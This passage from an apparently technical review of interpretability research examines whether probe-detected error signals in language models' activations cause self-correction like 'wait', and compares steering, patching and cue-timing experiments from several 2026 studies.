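Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it.

### Why an intervention can fail

These experiments are weak evidence for the comparison, though it may be right. Choosing among 12 attempts doesn't change the model's activations. It fails because the probe is poor at telling apart attempts at the same problem, as we would expect from an AUROC of about 0.65. Asking for a review only adds text. Even when the researchers requested a review only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by one point, so the model rarely corrected its mistakes.

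The steering formula is also an odd test. It replaces the activations with

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The part of h along ŵ is then multiplied by 1 − α. A strength of 1 removes it, but a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. If a state pointed away from "error" before, it now points strongly toward it. High strengths therefore don't push the model consistently toward correct reasoning.

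Patching replaces everything in the activations, including what the model needs to continue a sentence, so incoherent output is weak evidence about the error signal. Removing just the error direction on the same problems raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This gain was probably only two problems out of 15, since all the model's scores in this experiment match multiples of one fifteenth.

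*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to recognize traces in which an error carries through to the answer. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed error rates no more than steering along a random direction, a comparison that makes the null result more convincing. A probe finds the direction that best predicts the outcome, but the model's later layers may not use that direction.

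An intervention can also change something other than its intended target. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) describes attempts to repair sign errors in mathematics. Steering turned minus signs into plus signs whether or not the minus was wrong, so it acted on the content of the answer rather than its correctness. Putting activations from correct runs into a faulty run repaired almost nothing, while putting activations from faulty runs into correct ones broke 79 of 107 correct answers in one model.

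Better methods sometimes succeed. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four methods on hazard detection. One fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than a random disturbance. Another fixed 19 of 79 and spoiled only 4 of 65. *COMPASS* (2026) steered a few selected parts of a model along a direction separating right from wrong answers. This made the model write out short calculations, which often corrected a wrong direct answer. A failure with one direction at one layer therefore doesn't rule out an effect from the same kind of signal elsewhere.

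More importantly for "wait", Yuan and colleagues judge all four interventions by correct answers. An error signal could make a model write "wait", or even admit a mistake, without enabling it to fix the mistake. Testing whether the signal causes "wait" would require planting an error, measuring how the internal signal changes, and then steering the signal back to its normal level. If "wait" became as rare as it is after a correct step, the signal would be part of the cause, but if it stayed common, something else in the model could produce the word.

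### Using the signal to time a cue

Even a signal that can't correct errors could help determine when to insert a cue. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) tests this on GSM8K with a predictor that uses the model's activations to flag likely failures. Always inserting "Hmm" lowered accuracy by 36 points, while inserting it only when the predictor flagged a failure lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A different insertion, which added a reasoning step, corrected 26 of 90 flagged wrong answers but made 14 right answers wrong.

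Kou and colleagues tried the reverse and blocked the model's own markers after steps where a few options held most of the next-token probability. The method did not meet its pre-registered criteria on the four models they tested.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), models rated their confidence as they reasoned, but these ratings rarely reflected their mistakes. The models did respond when the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty at the point of the error. An inserted cue can therefore provide a warning that the model would not have written itself.
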